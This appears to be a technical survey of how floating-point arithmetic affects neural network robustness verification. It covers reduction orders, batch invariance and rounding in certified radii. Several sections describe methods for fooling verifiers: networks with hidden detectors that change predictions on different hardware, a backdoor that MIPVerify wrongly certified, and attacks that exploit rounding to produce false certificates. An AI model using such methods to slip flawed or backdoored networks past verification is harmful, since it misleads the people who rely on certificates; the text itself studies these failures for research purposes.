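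Flushing subnormal numbers to zero can make two ways of comparing scores disagree. Suppose A scores 1.5 × 2^-126 and B scores 2^-126. A direct comparison shows that A is larger. Subtracting the scores should give a margin of 2^-127, but that number is subnormal, so the processor returns 0, which looks like a tie. Gradual underflow prevents this because it never rounds the difference between two unequal finite float32 numbers to zero.

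Flushing subnormal numbers to zero usually has a negligible effect in float32, since it changes a result by less than 2^-126, about 10^-38. Murray's error analysis assumes gradual underflow, but extending it to flushing changes only the constants for absolute error. Flushing matters more in float16, because the smallest positive normal number is 2^-14, about 0.00006, and networks produce numbers that small. On AMD's MI200 processors, the 16-bit matrix instructions flush their inputs and outputs. According to PyTorch's documentation, some models may fail to train under these conditions, so by default PyTorch uses an alternative float16 implementation for the backward pass, which computes gradients. The forward pass, which produces the predictions, still uses the original instructions.

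### Exponentials and other elementary functions

Instead of ReLU, some networks use activation functions such as tanh or the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), which depend on elementary functions. IEEE 754 recommends that languages provide correctly rounded versions of exp, tanh and similar functions, but does not require them to.

Units in the last place, or ulps, measure the error of libraries that don't round correctly. One ulp is the gap between the floating-point numbers just below and just above the exact value, so in single precision it is 2^-23 for values between 1 and 2. A correctly rounded result is never more than half an ulp from the exact value.

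The difficulty of rounding a function's result correctly is known as the table maker's dilemma. Suppose a program has to round a value to four decimal digits and has computed it as 0.12345000, give or take one in the last place. The exact value could be just below the halfway point and round to 0.1234, or just above it and round to 0.1235. Computing more digits may settle the question or may produce more zeros. Mathematicians can work out how many digits are enough for a particular function, but NVIDIA notes that most libraries don't guarantee correct rounding and publish an error bound instead. The double-precision sine in NVIDIA's own library can be 2 ulps away from the correctly rounded result. NVIDIA also shows a short C program that computes the cosine of 5,992,555 and prints different answers when compiled for 32-bit and 64-bit systems.

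The C standard leaves the behaviour of its mathematical functions to each implementation, so a property of a program that calls tanh has no definite meaning until an implementation of tanh is chosen. Manino and colleagues faced this problem when they assembled a collection of neural network programs in C for testing software verifiers. They used two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. MUSL guarantees correct rounding for the float32 square root but only a "small ulp error" for its other functions. CORE-MATH rounds its functions correctly, using algorithms with formal proofs, but it doesn't include a square root, and its float32 sine and cosine use 128-bit arithmetic, which most software verifiers don't support.

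Correct rounding determines the function completely, so any two libraries that achieve it agree on every bit. An error bound of 1 ulp permits at least two answers wherever the exact value isn't a float32 number, so a vast number of functions satisfy it. Such a bound is enough for a verifier that only needs to bound the total error, since an ulp or two is comparable to a few extra roundings, but not for one that is supposed to analyse the exact function f̂.

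Relaxed division raises the same problem. Intel's *CUDA vs OpenCL math builtin precision* compares CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, with OpenCL, a standard for processors from many manufacturers. OpenCL allows an error of up to 2.5 ulps in float32 division, so an OpenCL program may not have access to the correctly rounded division that IEEE 754 requires.

Even with a correctly rounded exp, a program that computes 1/(1 + e^−x) may not return the float32 number nearest to the true sigmoid, because it rounds after the exponential, the addition and the division. The formula (1 + tanh(x/2))/2 defines the same function over the reals but is rounded differently. Murray avoids the issue by analysing only activation functions that cause no rounding, such as ReLU. Park and colleagues allow activation functions with bounded ulp errors, because practical versions of exp, tanh and the activation function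 GELU may be several ulps from the correctly rounded value.

### What a float32 property has to specify

A statement such as "this network is robust at x in float32" has a definite truth value once its author has settled the following:

- which inputs count: every float32 point in the region, or only those that the system's preprocessing can produce, and by what formula;
- whether the distance and the radius ε are exact or rounded;
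- how the program picks a class when scores tie, overflow or become NaN, and what its ReLU does with a NaN;
- the format of the weights, the products and the running sums, including modes such as TF32;
- the rounding direction, and whether division and square root follow the standard;
- the order in which each sum adds its terms, which may change with the batch size;
- where a fused multiply-add replaces a separate multiplication and addition;
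- whether the processor keeps subnormal numbers or flushes them, as inputs and as results;
- the formula for each activation function and the library that computes its exponentials.

Murray describes the float32 runs in the experiments as rounding every operation to nearest, with gradual underflow, which settles several of these points. An author can also leave a point open and claim the property for every permitted choice. This claim is stronger and harder to prove, but it still holds after a change of compiler or processor as long as the new one stays within the permitted choices.

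## One order of operations, or every order, as the target

Most of the choices involved in stating a float32 property have only a few options. For example, a processor either keeps subnormal numbers or flushes them to zero, and a program either fuses a multiplication with an addition or rounds twice. The order of additions is harder to settle, because a sum of a few hundred terms has too many possible orders to list. An author can prove the property for one specified order or try to prove it for all of them.

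### Counting the orders

Park and colleagues define a reduction order as a sequence of steps. Each step takes two numbers from a list and replaces them with their rounded sum, so a list of n numbers shrinks to one after n − 1 steps. Three terms allow the three groupings tried earlier on 2^24, 1 and −2^24:

(x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃,  (x₁ ⊕ x₃) ⊕ x₂,  (x₂ ⊕ x₃) ⊕ x₁.

Swapping the two sides of a single addition changes nothing, since a ⊕ b equals b ⊕ a.

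An expression tree holds the same information. Its leaves are the terms, and each addition joins two branches. It is better to count trees than step sequences, because (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₃ ⊕ x₄) gives the same result whichever bracket the computer evaluates first. Four terms therefore have 18 step sequences but only 15 trees.

A tree with n − 1 leaves has n − 2 additions, which makes 2n − 3 points in all. A new term can join at any of these points, where the computer adds it to the value found there. Each new term therefore multiplies the number of trees by 2n − 3, and n terms have

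1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3) = (2n − 3)!!

trees. Ten terms have 34,459,425. A first-layer neuron of an MNIST network, with its 784 products, has more than 10^2161.

Park and colleagues define a network by choosing one order of addition for each length of sum and using it in every layer. This lets them prove results about what floating-point networks can represent, whichever order a machine uses.

### One output or a set of outputs

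Under the fixed-order target, the network is a function with one output per input. The neural network programs in C that Manino and colleagues collected fit this target because a loop in the source code fixes the order of each sum, as long as the compiler doesn't reorder the additions.

Szász and colleagues use a more general definition, which also covers systems whose order can change between runs. Let E be a deployment environment, meaning everything that fixes the computed numbers, and let E(x) be the set of margins that the environment can produce on input x. For a region D, the property is

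for every x in D ∩ Fⁿ and every z in E(x), z ≥ 0,

with one such condition for each competing class. If the environment always computes in the same way, E(x) has a single member and the formula describes the fixed-order target. The any-order target puts into E(x) the result of every tree for every sum in the network.

A proof for the any-order target still holds after any change that only reorders additions, but the target includes outputs that no actual program produces. Suppose two neurons have identical weights, and the next layer subtracts one's output from the other's. A program that adds both sums in the same order always gets 0. The any-order target lets each neuron add in its own order, so if both add the products 2^24, 1 and −2^24, one can output 1 while the other outputs 0. A verifier for this target would have to reject the property that the two neurons agree, even though it holds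 in every program that uses the same order for both.

### What sets the order in a running system

On a graphics processor, the kernel for a matrix product divides the output into tiles and gives each tile to a group of cores, which computes the long sums a block at a time. If there are too few tiles to use all the cores, the kernel can also split each sum into parts, compute the parts in parallel and then add the results. The exact sum of the four terms 2^24, 1, 1 and −2^24 is 2, but adding them from left to right in float32 gives 0. Splitting the sum in half gives (2^24 ⊕ 1) ⊕ (1 ⊕ −2^24), which is 1.

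*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how software makes these choices for large language models. A kernel bases its split on the matrix sizes. Large models spread their sums over several processors, and the communication library that combines the partial sums chooses its method based on message size, number of processors and network layout.

Computers usually process several inputs together in a batch. The batch is one dimension of the matrix, so a larger batch can lead to a different tile or split. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a user who repeatedly submits the same text to a language model can get different outputs because other users' requests share the batch. An input's position in the batch can also affect the output. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) moved a text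 to another row of a batch of the same shape, which changed the order of the sums on their graphics processor and shifted the class scores by about 10^-5.

Another possible cause is atomic addition, in which many threads add their results to one memory location as each finishes. The order then depends on timing and can differ from run to run. Rhyner and colleagues note that atomic additions are common in the backward pass of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. They are rare in the forward pass. In an article quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab says that a typical forward pass often contains none. The company names varying load, which changes the batch size, as the main reason that language model services give different answers to the same question.

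*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that Schlögl and colleagues (2023) traced differences in network outputs to auto-tuning, in which the software times several kernels on the hardware just before running a network and keeps the fastest. Those kernels may add in different orders, so the same program can compute different numbers on two machines.

For convolutions, a library may even change which terms it adds. Take a filter with weights g₀, g₁ and g₂ and inputs d₀, d₁ and d₂. The direct method computes d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂. Winograd's method, which needs fewer multiplications when it computes neighbouring outputs together, uses

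(d₀ − d₂)g₀ + (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2 + (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2.

The two formulas are equal over the reals. Suppose the weights are 1, 0 and 0 and the inputs are 0.5, 0 and 2^24. The direct method gives 0.5 in every order, because the other two products are zero. Winograd's method first computes 0.5 − 2^24, which rounds to −2^24, and ends with −2^24 + 2^23 + 2^23 = 0. A proof that covers every order of the direct sum therefore doesn't cover a library that switches to Winograd's method.

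Matrix units that add several numbers at once cause a similar problem, because a binary tree of additions doesn't describe them. Rhyner and colleagues also point out that manufacturers round the intermediate results of low-precision matrix products differently, so the same order of operations can give different bits on AMD and NVIDIA processors.

Verifying a fixed order of operations requires knowing that order, and finding it for a compiled library may take experiments. In *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees*, Sao, Miniskar and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the tree of additions that NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses to sum an array. They also discuss FPRev, a tool that infers the order used by compiled code. The tree affects both reproducibility and accuracy. For 4,096 random terms that average zero, their model predicts that the typical error of left-to-right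 addition is about 13 times that of a balanced tree.

### How far the outputs move

Reordering operations has very little effect in ordinary float32 classifiers. Kasa and colleagues trained 180 text classifiers and changed only the batch shape. In 226,104 float32 comparisons, no predicted label changed and no probability moved by as much as 10^-5. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose unit roundoff is 65,536 times that of float32, the same kind of change moved one predicted probability by 56.7 percentage points.

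Labels changed only where two classes were nearly tied, and Kasa and colleagues prove that they cannot change elsewhere. Let T be half the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. No single probability can change by more than T, so the gap between two classes can close by at most 2T. A label whose lead in probability exceeds 2T therefore cannot change. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) similarly concludes that, for a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, reordering the terms can change the class only near the boundary. Its experiment placed inputs exactly on the boundary and tried every permutation of the terms.

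This is less reassuring for a certificate than for a test set. Most test inputs have comfortable margins, but a robustness certificate covers every input in its region, including the one with the smallest margin. That margin may be close to zero if the verifier certifies the largest radius it can.

Language models are more sensitive, because each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran two models on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, at three levels of server load. They used SGLang, a program for serving language models, and turned off random sampling. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Each model's overall accuracy moved by only about 0.3 percentage points, so monitoring accuracy alone would have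 missed nearly all of these changes.

Narrower formats make the effect larger. When Rhyner and colleagues divided a model among four processors instead of two, 18 times as many of its next-word predictions changed with MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as with bfloat16. Changing the serving software can matter even more. Kasa and colleagues cite measurements in which doing so shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points on the same model and hardware. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such deviations to identify the hardware and software behind a model.

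### Kernels that keep the order

When Kasa and colleagues ran the same batch twice, they got identical bits on every configuration they tried, but changing the batch size changed the bits. *CoRun* (2026) defines a stronger property than repeatability, called batch invariance, which a kernel has if a request gets the same output regardless of the other requests in its batch and its position among them.

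The basic remedy is to fix the reduction tree, which *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) lists as a first approach to reproducible sums. The paper also warns that more accurate summation doesn't by itself make results reproducible. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab applied the remedy to language models and released batch-invariant kernels for matrix products, attention and normalisation. According to LMSYS, SGLang's deterministic mode builds on this work. Another widely used serving program, vLLM, has a similar mode.

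These modes are slow because they cannot use the fastest kernel for each batch. Xin and colleagues measured between 1.67 and 10.3 times the usual time per word or word fragment on systems with several graphics processors. The slowdown was smaller for the text classifiers of Kasa and colleagues, where single inputs took almost no extra time and large batches took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as usual. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that on shared servers, if one request in a batch needs a deterministic answer, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56 per cent in one test.

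Later systems keep the fast kernels and limit what varies around them. *CoRun* pads batches so that each stage of the computation always has the same shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape and reports a slowdown of 5.4 to 6.9 per cent in vLLM, whose own batch-invariant mode more than doubled the running time. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, so the differences come from software that switches between kernels according to the batch. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that drive this switching and replaces them with constants. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as usual per word or word fragment.

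A batch-invariant system reduces E(x) to a single output, so a fixed-order target exists even when traffic varies. The verifier still has to know which order the system uses, and the source code may not be enough to determine it. Xin and colleagues found that 18 configurations of one kernel gave identical bits, while two tile widths of another gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities, and nothing in the code distinguished the two cases. Their guarantee holds only within one deployment, for one model and one set of constants, and they repeat the analysis for each version of the serving software.

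### Sums that are the same in every order

Some networks avoid the problem because their sums never round. *Spec2Weights* (2026) shows that this holds if every product in a neuron's sum, and the neuron's bias, is a whole number times the same power of two, the magnitudes of these whole numbers add up to at most 2^24, and the power of two is within limits that rule out overflow and underflow. Every partial sum is then that power of two times a whole number of magnitude at most 2^24, which float32 stores exactly. The result is therefore the same in every order, with or without fused multiply-add.

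A first-layer MNIST neuron can meet the condition if its inputs are whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 and its weights are whole numbers from −83 to 83. The products then add up to at most 784 × 255 × 83 = 16,593,360, so a bias of up to 183,856 keeps the total within 16,777,216.

If every layer meets the condition, the real-number, fixed-order and any-order targets all agree on the inputs the condition covers. *Spec2Weights* uses this for small networks with finitely many possible inputs, such as one that checks whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid. Running such a network in float32 on every possible input is a proof that holds for any order of operations.

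Sums in ordinary float32 networks are rarely exact in every order, because the product of two 24-bit numbers can need 48 bits. Narrow formats come much closer to this. During the training of an 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4, Rhyner and colleagues found that 99.2 per cent of matrix-product outputs needed at most 24 bits in any order. Their system checks this while the model trains and recomputes the remaining outputs exactly. Because the results are exact, they were identical bit for bit on AMD and NVIDIA processors, which a fixed order alone can't guarantee. On the AMD hardware, the system lengthened training steps by 11.8 to 60.5 per cent for the larger inputs tested.

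### Intervals in the right and the wrong order

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the full-precision output f(x), even though the verifier computes in floating point. They call it practically sound if its bounds contain every output in E(x). Outward rounding provides theoretical soundness, and they describe when it also provides practical soundness.

Interval analysis is practically sound if the verifier repeats the network's additions in the same order and format. If it follows a different order, its interval can miss the deployed output. Take 512 ones, then 2^24, then −2^24, with an exact sum of 512. Both the float32 result and the interval depend on the order:

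| Order of additions | Float32 result | Interval for that order |
|---|---|---|
| all the ones, then 2^24, then −2^24 | 512 | [512, 512] |
| 2^24, then the ones singly, then −2^24 | 0 | [0, 1024] |
| 2^24, then the ones in threes with a final pair, then −2^24 | 682 | [342, 682] |

In the written order, float32 can represent every partial sum, so no rounding occurs and the interval is the single point 512. If 2^24 comes first, adding each 1 gives a number exactly halfway between two float32 numbers, and the tie rounds down to 2^24. None of the 512 ones changes the sum, so the result is 0, which lies outside the interval from the written order.

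Adding the ones in threes has the opposite effect. The exact sum 2^24 + 3 lies halfway between 2^24 + 2 and 2^24 + 4, and the tie rounds up to 2^24 + 4. The same happens at 2^24 + 7 and for the rest of the 170 groups, so the total gains 4 for every 3 ones.

Szász and colleagues show that sorting the terms does not always find the most extreme results, so checking only sorted orders is not enough to cover every order. In the same sum, adding the terms from smallest to largest gives 512, and adding them from largest to smallest gives 0. Sorting by magnitude, in either direction, also gives 512, so none of these orders gives 682.

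They conjecture that finding the extreme orders is computationally intractable. In the nearest known result, Kao and Wang proved that finding the order with the smallest worst-case error is NP-hard when a sum has both positive and negative terms. Their proof concerns a bound on the error rather than the largest and smallest results that rounding can produce, so the conjecture remains unproved.

### An experiment with detectors

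To test whether real verifiers have this weakness, Szász and colleagues built networks containing a detector that responds to a feature of the environment, such as the number format or the order in which the terms of a sum are added. The network classifies normally in the environment that the verifier models, but the detector changes the prediction in another environment.

With the same stored weights, one of these networks had an accuracy of either 98.11 per cent or 0.11 per cent, depending on the library, the device and the batch size. A customer could find that it classified very well on one machine, then move it to another and get almost every answer wrong.

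All ten verifier configurations in the experiment failed the precision test, in which the network reacts to the number format, and the hardest of the tests based on order. Careful rounding inside the verifier did not prevent these failures. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026), a later summary by one of the group, gives a small 64-bit example of the reason. If the verifier adds 1 and 1 before adding 2^53, its interval contains only 2^53 + 2, but a program that starts with 2^53 and then adds each 1 in turn outputs 2^53.

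These networks were designed to fail, so the results don't show how often ordinary training produces networks like them. The float32 measurements by Kasa and colleagues suggest that it rarely does. But people also verify networks they received from someone else, and a certificate gives little assurance if the supplier can predict which arithmetic the verifier will assume.

### The argument for the deployed network

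Szász and colleagues argue that verification should target the deployed network because its purpose is to guarantee the safety of deployed networks. That is the purpose when a certificate supports a decision to put a system into use. It is less clearly the purpose in research that compares training methods or studies how robustness depends on a network's size, since those networks may never be deployed and hardware-independent results are easier to compare.

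The argument also requires that the deployed network be a different function from f, which is hard to dispute. Whether the two functions differ enough to matter depends on the network and the format. The networks with detectors show that test-set accuracy can't determine whether they do.

A proof about f, or about one order of operations, doesn't automatically apply to another order, as the sum of 512 ones shows. This is a reason to make the final claim about the deployed network, whichever function the proof starts from. The verifier itself doesn't have to work directly with floating-point operations, as Murray's certifier demonstrates.

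The hardest requirement to meet is a description of the environment, because the order of operations may be unknown at the time of verification. The network's owner may not have chosen the hardware yet, or may rent it from a company that changes it without notice. Auto-tuning may select kernels only when the program starts, and the batch size may depend on how many people are using the service. But the fixed-order target is realistic for a small controller that runs a fixed C program on one processor.

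A library update can replace a kernel and change the order of operations, so a proof for the old order may not hold for the new one. The owner can keep the old library and miss later security fixes and speed improvements, or verify the network again after every update. Batch-invariant software keeps the order from changing with traffic, but a library update can still change it.

The any-order target avoids both difficulties, as long as the system only reorders additions. Its main problem is that precise bounds are hard to compute. If the conjecture about extreme orders is right, no efficient method computes the exact range of every sum, but a verifier can still be sound with a range that is too wide. For the 512 ones, the standard error bound that Sao and colleagues quote, which holds for every order, allows any result within about 1,026 of the exact sum, or from about −514 to 1,538. The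 results found above run from 0 to 682. Over many layers, this extra width can grow until the verifier no longer certifies properties that are true in every order.

Szász announced in February 2026 that the group in Szeged, Hungary, had developed an algorithm that handles changes in the order of operations and had built it into two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. According to the announcement, only these verifiers could bound the effect of the detectors. Szász said the work was being prepared for publication, but no paper had appeared by early December 2026, so there are no public figures for how tight the bounds are or how large a network the method can handle.

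## Properties that hold for one target and fail for another

By definition, a property that holds for every order of additions also holds for each single order, provided the other numerical choices stay the same. The converse is false, as the sum of 2^24, 1 and −2^24 shows. A property that holds for the real-number target need not hold for a floating-point target, or vice versa, and networks with a single input are enough to prove this.

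### A bias that erases the input

Take a network with one hidden neuron and one output,

y = ReLU(x + 2^24) − 2^24,

for x between 0.25 and 0.75. Over the reals the ReLU is always active, the two constants cancel, and y = x. In float32 the numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart, so x + 2^24 rounds back to 2^24 and y = 0 for every x in the range. In float64 the gap at that size is only 2^-28. Every float32 number in the range is a multiple of 2^-25, so float64 loses nothing and y = x again.

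The property "y is always positive" is therefore true over the reals and in float64, but false in float32. The reverse holds for "y is never positive". Changing the order of additions does not change these results, because each neuron adds only one product to its bias.

The network becomes a classifier if y is the score of class A and class B has a constant score of 0.1. The real-valued network predicts A throughout the range, with a margin of at least about 0.15, while the float32 network predicts B on every input.

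Without the ReLU, the expression (x + 2^24) − 2^24 is still x over the reals, but in float32 it takes only the values 0, 2 and 4 as x runs from 0 to 4. A network whose activation function returns its input unchanged is, over the reals, a linear function plus a constant, however many layers it has. Park and colleagues prove that in float32, four layers of such a network are enough to reproduce any function from inputs of magnitude below 2^126 to float32 outputs, for any fixed order of additions. Over the reals, such a network can only separate two classes with a flat boundary, but the same stored weights, run in float32, can produce any labelling of these inputs. The theorem proves that such weights exist, but it isn't evidence that training finds them.

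Rounding can also make a network give the same output for two inputs that have different outputs in real arithmetic. Park and colleagues show this for one-input networks with a correctly rounded cosine activation. If such a network has finite outputs for all float32 inputs up to 2^26 in magnitude, it gives the same output for 0 and for 2^-149, the smallest positive float32 number.

### An equation that only some arithmetics can solve

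A neuron with weight 3 and bias −1 computes 3x − 1 before its activation function. The property that this value is never 0 for x between 0 and 1 is false over the reals, because x = 1/3 gives 0.

Float32 doesn't contain 1/3. The nearest float32 number is 11,184,811/2^25, and three times that is exactly 1 + 2^-25. If the neuron computes 3x − 1 by rounding after each operation, the product rounds to 1 and the output is 0. The property that the output is never 0 is therefore false in float32 as well as over the reals, but with a different counterexample. A fused multiply-add rounds only once, so it returns 2^-25 for this input. The property is true with the fused operation because 3x − 1 is never exactly 0 when the denominator of x is a power of two, and it is never small enough to underflow for any float32 input.

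With separate operations, only one of the more than a billion float32 inputs from 0 to 1 violates the property, so random testing would almost certainly miss it. A complete verifier for the real-valued network would correctly return 1/3 as a counterexample. Replaying it in float32 requires rounding it to 11,184,811/2^25, which violates the property if the compiler kept the operations separate but not if it fused them.

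### An increasing function that decreases

SoftSign, defined as x/(1 + |x|), is a cheap substitute for the sigmoid. It rises steadily over the reals. Manino and colleagues give a pair of float32 inputs for which it falls: 15 and a number about 0.0000029 larger. The larger input is three float32 steps above 15, and the steps in between show what happens:

| x | 1 + x in float32 | SoftSign in float32 |
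|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 2^-20 | 16 | 0.9375 + 2^-24 |
| 15 + 2 × 2^-20 | 16 + 2^-19 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3 × 2^-20 | 16 + 2^-18 | 0.9375 − 2^-24 |

Float32 numbers are 2^-20 apart just below 16 and 2^-19 apart just above it, so the denominator can't increase in the same steps as the numerator. In the last row, the numerator has grown by three units of 2^-20, while the denominator has grown by four because a tie rounded up. The exact function rises by less than a fifth of an output step over the whole range, too little to offset the denominator's extra growth.

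The failure occurs because x appears twice in the formula and rounding affects the two occurrences differently. Addition and division each preserve order when they round, so the formula 1 − 1/(1 + x), which defines the same function for positive x but uses x only once, never decreases in float32 as x grows. By the same reasoning, the output of a ReLU network without negative weights never decreases when any input grows, as long as the network uses IEEE additions in a fixed order.

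The failure matters for verification because the easy way to bound an increasing function over an interval is to evaluate it at the two ends. For the interval in the table, this gives a lower bound of 0.9375 and an upper bound of 0.9375 − 2^-24. These bounds are in the wrong order, and the function's largest value on the interval exceeds both.

Other functions besides SoftSign have properties that fail in floating point. Manino and colleagues tested 57 properties of common activation functions, such as monotonicity, symmetry and simple linear bounds, on every float32 input. Thirteen failed, as did 16 of 58 similar properties of functions such as the exponential, the logarithm and the sine.

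### Lipschitz constants at small distances

Over the reals, the function (x + 2^24) − 2^24 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its output never changes by more than its input. In float32, the output goes from 0 at x = 1 to 2 at the next float32 number, 1 + 2^-23. That change is 2^24 (about 16.8 million) times as large as the change in the input.

Even without large constants, the output can change by 2^24 times as much as the input. When x is 2^-24, the exact value of x + 1 is halfway between two float32 values and rounds to 1. The next float32 input is 2^-47 larger, and there the sum rounds to 1 + 2^-23.

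A float32 network with finite outputs always has a Lipschitz constant, because it has finitely many inputs. But the constant is too large to be useful. If the Lipschitz constant of the margin is 2^24, a margin of 2 guarantees the prediction only within a distance of about 10^-7 from the input.

The jumps matter less at larger distances. Suppose that rounding changes the output by at most D anywhere in the region, and that L is the Lipschitz constant of the real-valued network. Two floating-point outputs at distance δ then differ by at most

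Lδ + 2D.

With L = 1 and D = 10^-6, the rounding term is negligible at δ = 0.3 but twenty times as large as the other term at δ = 10^-7.

Jia and Rinard observed this in a trained network. They took an MNIST image that a verifier had certified and changed one pixel by up to 10^-6 in either direction. The same ReLUs stayed active throughout, so in real arithmetic the scores would have changed in exact proportion to the change in the pixel. But the computed scores fluctuated irregularly, sometimes by much more than the pixel had changed.

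### First attacks on trained networks

Jia and Rinard built an attack that exploits these fluctuations. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to resist adversarial changes, then certified the networks with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. Each pixel could change by at most 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

The attack first darkens a test image to the point where MIPVerify still certifies it but would not if the brightness factor were reduced by another 10^-7 or less. It then uses MIPVerify to search the region for the image with the margin closest to zero. Finally, it adds random changes of at most 2 × 10^-7 to patches of that image and keeps those that lower the margin in the running network. If the margin falls below zero, the certificate is false.

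They ran the attack on 32 images from each dataset with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two on a CPU and three on a graphics processor. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation based on Winograd's method, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these, and the other four for between 8 and 18 each. In 18 of the 82 cases the random changes weren't needed, because the image from MIPVerify already had a negative margin when the network ran.

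MIPVerify certified each image once, without reference to any implementation, so the differences between the five implementations come from how they execute the network. But the experiment can't establish that execution alone made certificates fail. MIPVerify relies on Gurobi, a commercial solver that computes in floating point and doesn't guarantee accurate answers, so some certificates may also have been false for the real-valued network.

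This attack failed against CROWN, a less precise verifier that uses linear bounds. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify an image so close to failing. Jia and Rinard's attack succeeded against CROWN only when they could also choose the network. They built one with random weights and set the bias of its last hidden neuron so that the neuron's input peaked at zero, which made its output always 0 in exact arithmetic. The competing class had a constant score of 10^-7. CROWN proved that the neuron never becomes active and certified the network. On all five implementations, however, small input changes were enough for rounding to push the neuron's output above 10^-7.

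A property can hold over the reals but fail in floating point partly because verifiers commonly drop a ReLU that is always active and merge the layers on either side into one. The merge is valid over the reals, but the running network still computes the layers one after the other. For ReLU(x + 2^24) − 2^24 with x in [0, 1], the merged network produces x, while the original network in float32 produces 0.

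### An error inside the solver

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also attacked MIPVerify, but exploited the verifier's own arithmetic. Their network runs in float64 and contains a neuron that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2^54. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last, as the neuron's bias, and gets the exact answer, 1. The solver inside MIPVerify adds the numbers in an order that the user can't control. If it adds 1 to ω first, the 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0.

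The network therefore switches to another class on some inputs, both over the reals and when it runs, but never in the solver's arithmetic. Zombori and colleagues tried 500 versions of the network with 17 values of ω each, using three solvers. MIPVerify wrongly certified all of them.

Weights as large as 2^54 are easy to notice, so the attackers replaced each one with a chain of 20 or 50 layers whose ordinary-looking weights multiply to the same number. MIPVerify still certified at least 92 per cent of these networks at the smallest ω and all of them at larger values.

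They then attached the switch to an MNIST classifier as a backdoor. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it would otherwise predict. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the backdoor has no effect on test accuracy. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.1 can always trigger it, so 100 per cent of the test images are vulnerable. MIPVerify reported 4.38 per cent, the same as for the original classifier.

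These certificates are false for the real-valued network, so a verifier using exact or outward-rounded arithmetic would not have issued them. It would still have certified the float32 classifier with the constant score of 0.1, because that classifier has the property in real arithmetic but not when it runs. The later detectors of Szász and colleagues, which respond to the number format or the order of additions, exploit this difference between the real-valued network and the running one.

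### Rounding in the radius

Both attacks needed something unusual, either darkened images or specially built weights. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unaltered test images and normally trained classifiers. The simplest case is a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x + b. Its exact certified radius is the distance from x to the boundary,

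R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

A program that evaluates this formula in floating point can return a radius slightly larger than the true one, so a counterexample may exist between the two. The attack moves x towards the boundary by the computed radius and then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point inputs.

The share of certificates refuted depends heavily on how the length of the change to the input is computed. When Jin and colleagues computed it in ordinary floating point, they refuted up to 23.24 per cent of the certificates of linear MNIST classifiers, and 44 of 45 classifiers had at least one failure. When they required a proved upper bound on the length to be within the radius, the highest rate was 0.16 per cent and only 11 classifiers had a failure. Most of the refutations in the first test therefore depend at least partly on rounding in the computed length, which is an error in applying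 the specification, not in the classifier.

The same caution applies to their neural network results, which all use the looser test. For one ordinary MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, they found 9,671 counterexamples that changed the prediction, then ran a mixed-integer verifier on each original image at the computed distance of its counterexample. It certified 1,531 of the images, or 15.83 per cent. Some of these counterexamples may lie slightly outside the certified region when measured exactly.

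These experiments also do not show how often rounding invalidates a certificate in normal use, where a user usually fixes both the image and the radius in advance. Jia and Rinard kept the radius at a standard value but adjusted the image, while Jin and colleagues kept the image and adjusted the radius.

### Counterexamples to an exact certifier

Murray tested that case with the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which computes with exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors of its own. Any false certificate therefore has to come from the network's execution. It wasn't obvious that any would exist, because the certifier uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole input space. This usually overstates how fast a margin can fall, and the overestimate might have been large enough to absorb the rounding errors.

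Murray used three float32 models from the certifier's original evaluation, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). The search looks for two points that the running network classifies differently, although the certifier certifies one of them at a radius that includes the other. It starts from a test image, uses a standard attack to find a nearby point across the decision boundary, and then bisects the line between the two. It then moves the certified point outwards to make the radius as large as possible.

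Murray stopped after finding 30 pairs for each model and format. The radii depend closely on the format:

| Format | Unit roundoff | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 2^-11 | about 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |
| float32 | 2^-24 | about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| float64 | 2^-53 | about 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |

The unit roundoff grows by a factor of about 540 million from float64 to float32, and both ends of the range grow by a factor of about 400 million. From float32 to float16, the unit roundoff grows by a factor of 8,192, and the ends of the range grow by factors of about 10,000 and 4,500. The float16 runs also rounded the stored weights, so part of that difference comes from changing the network.

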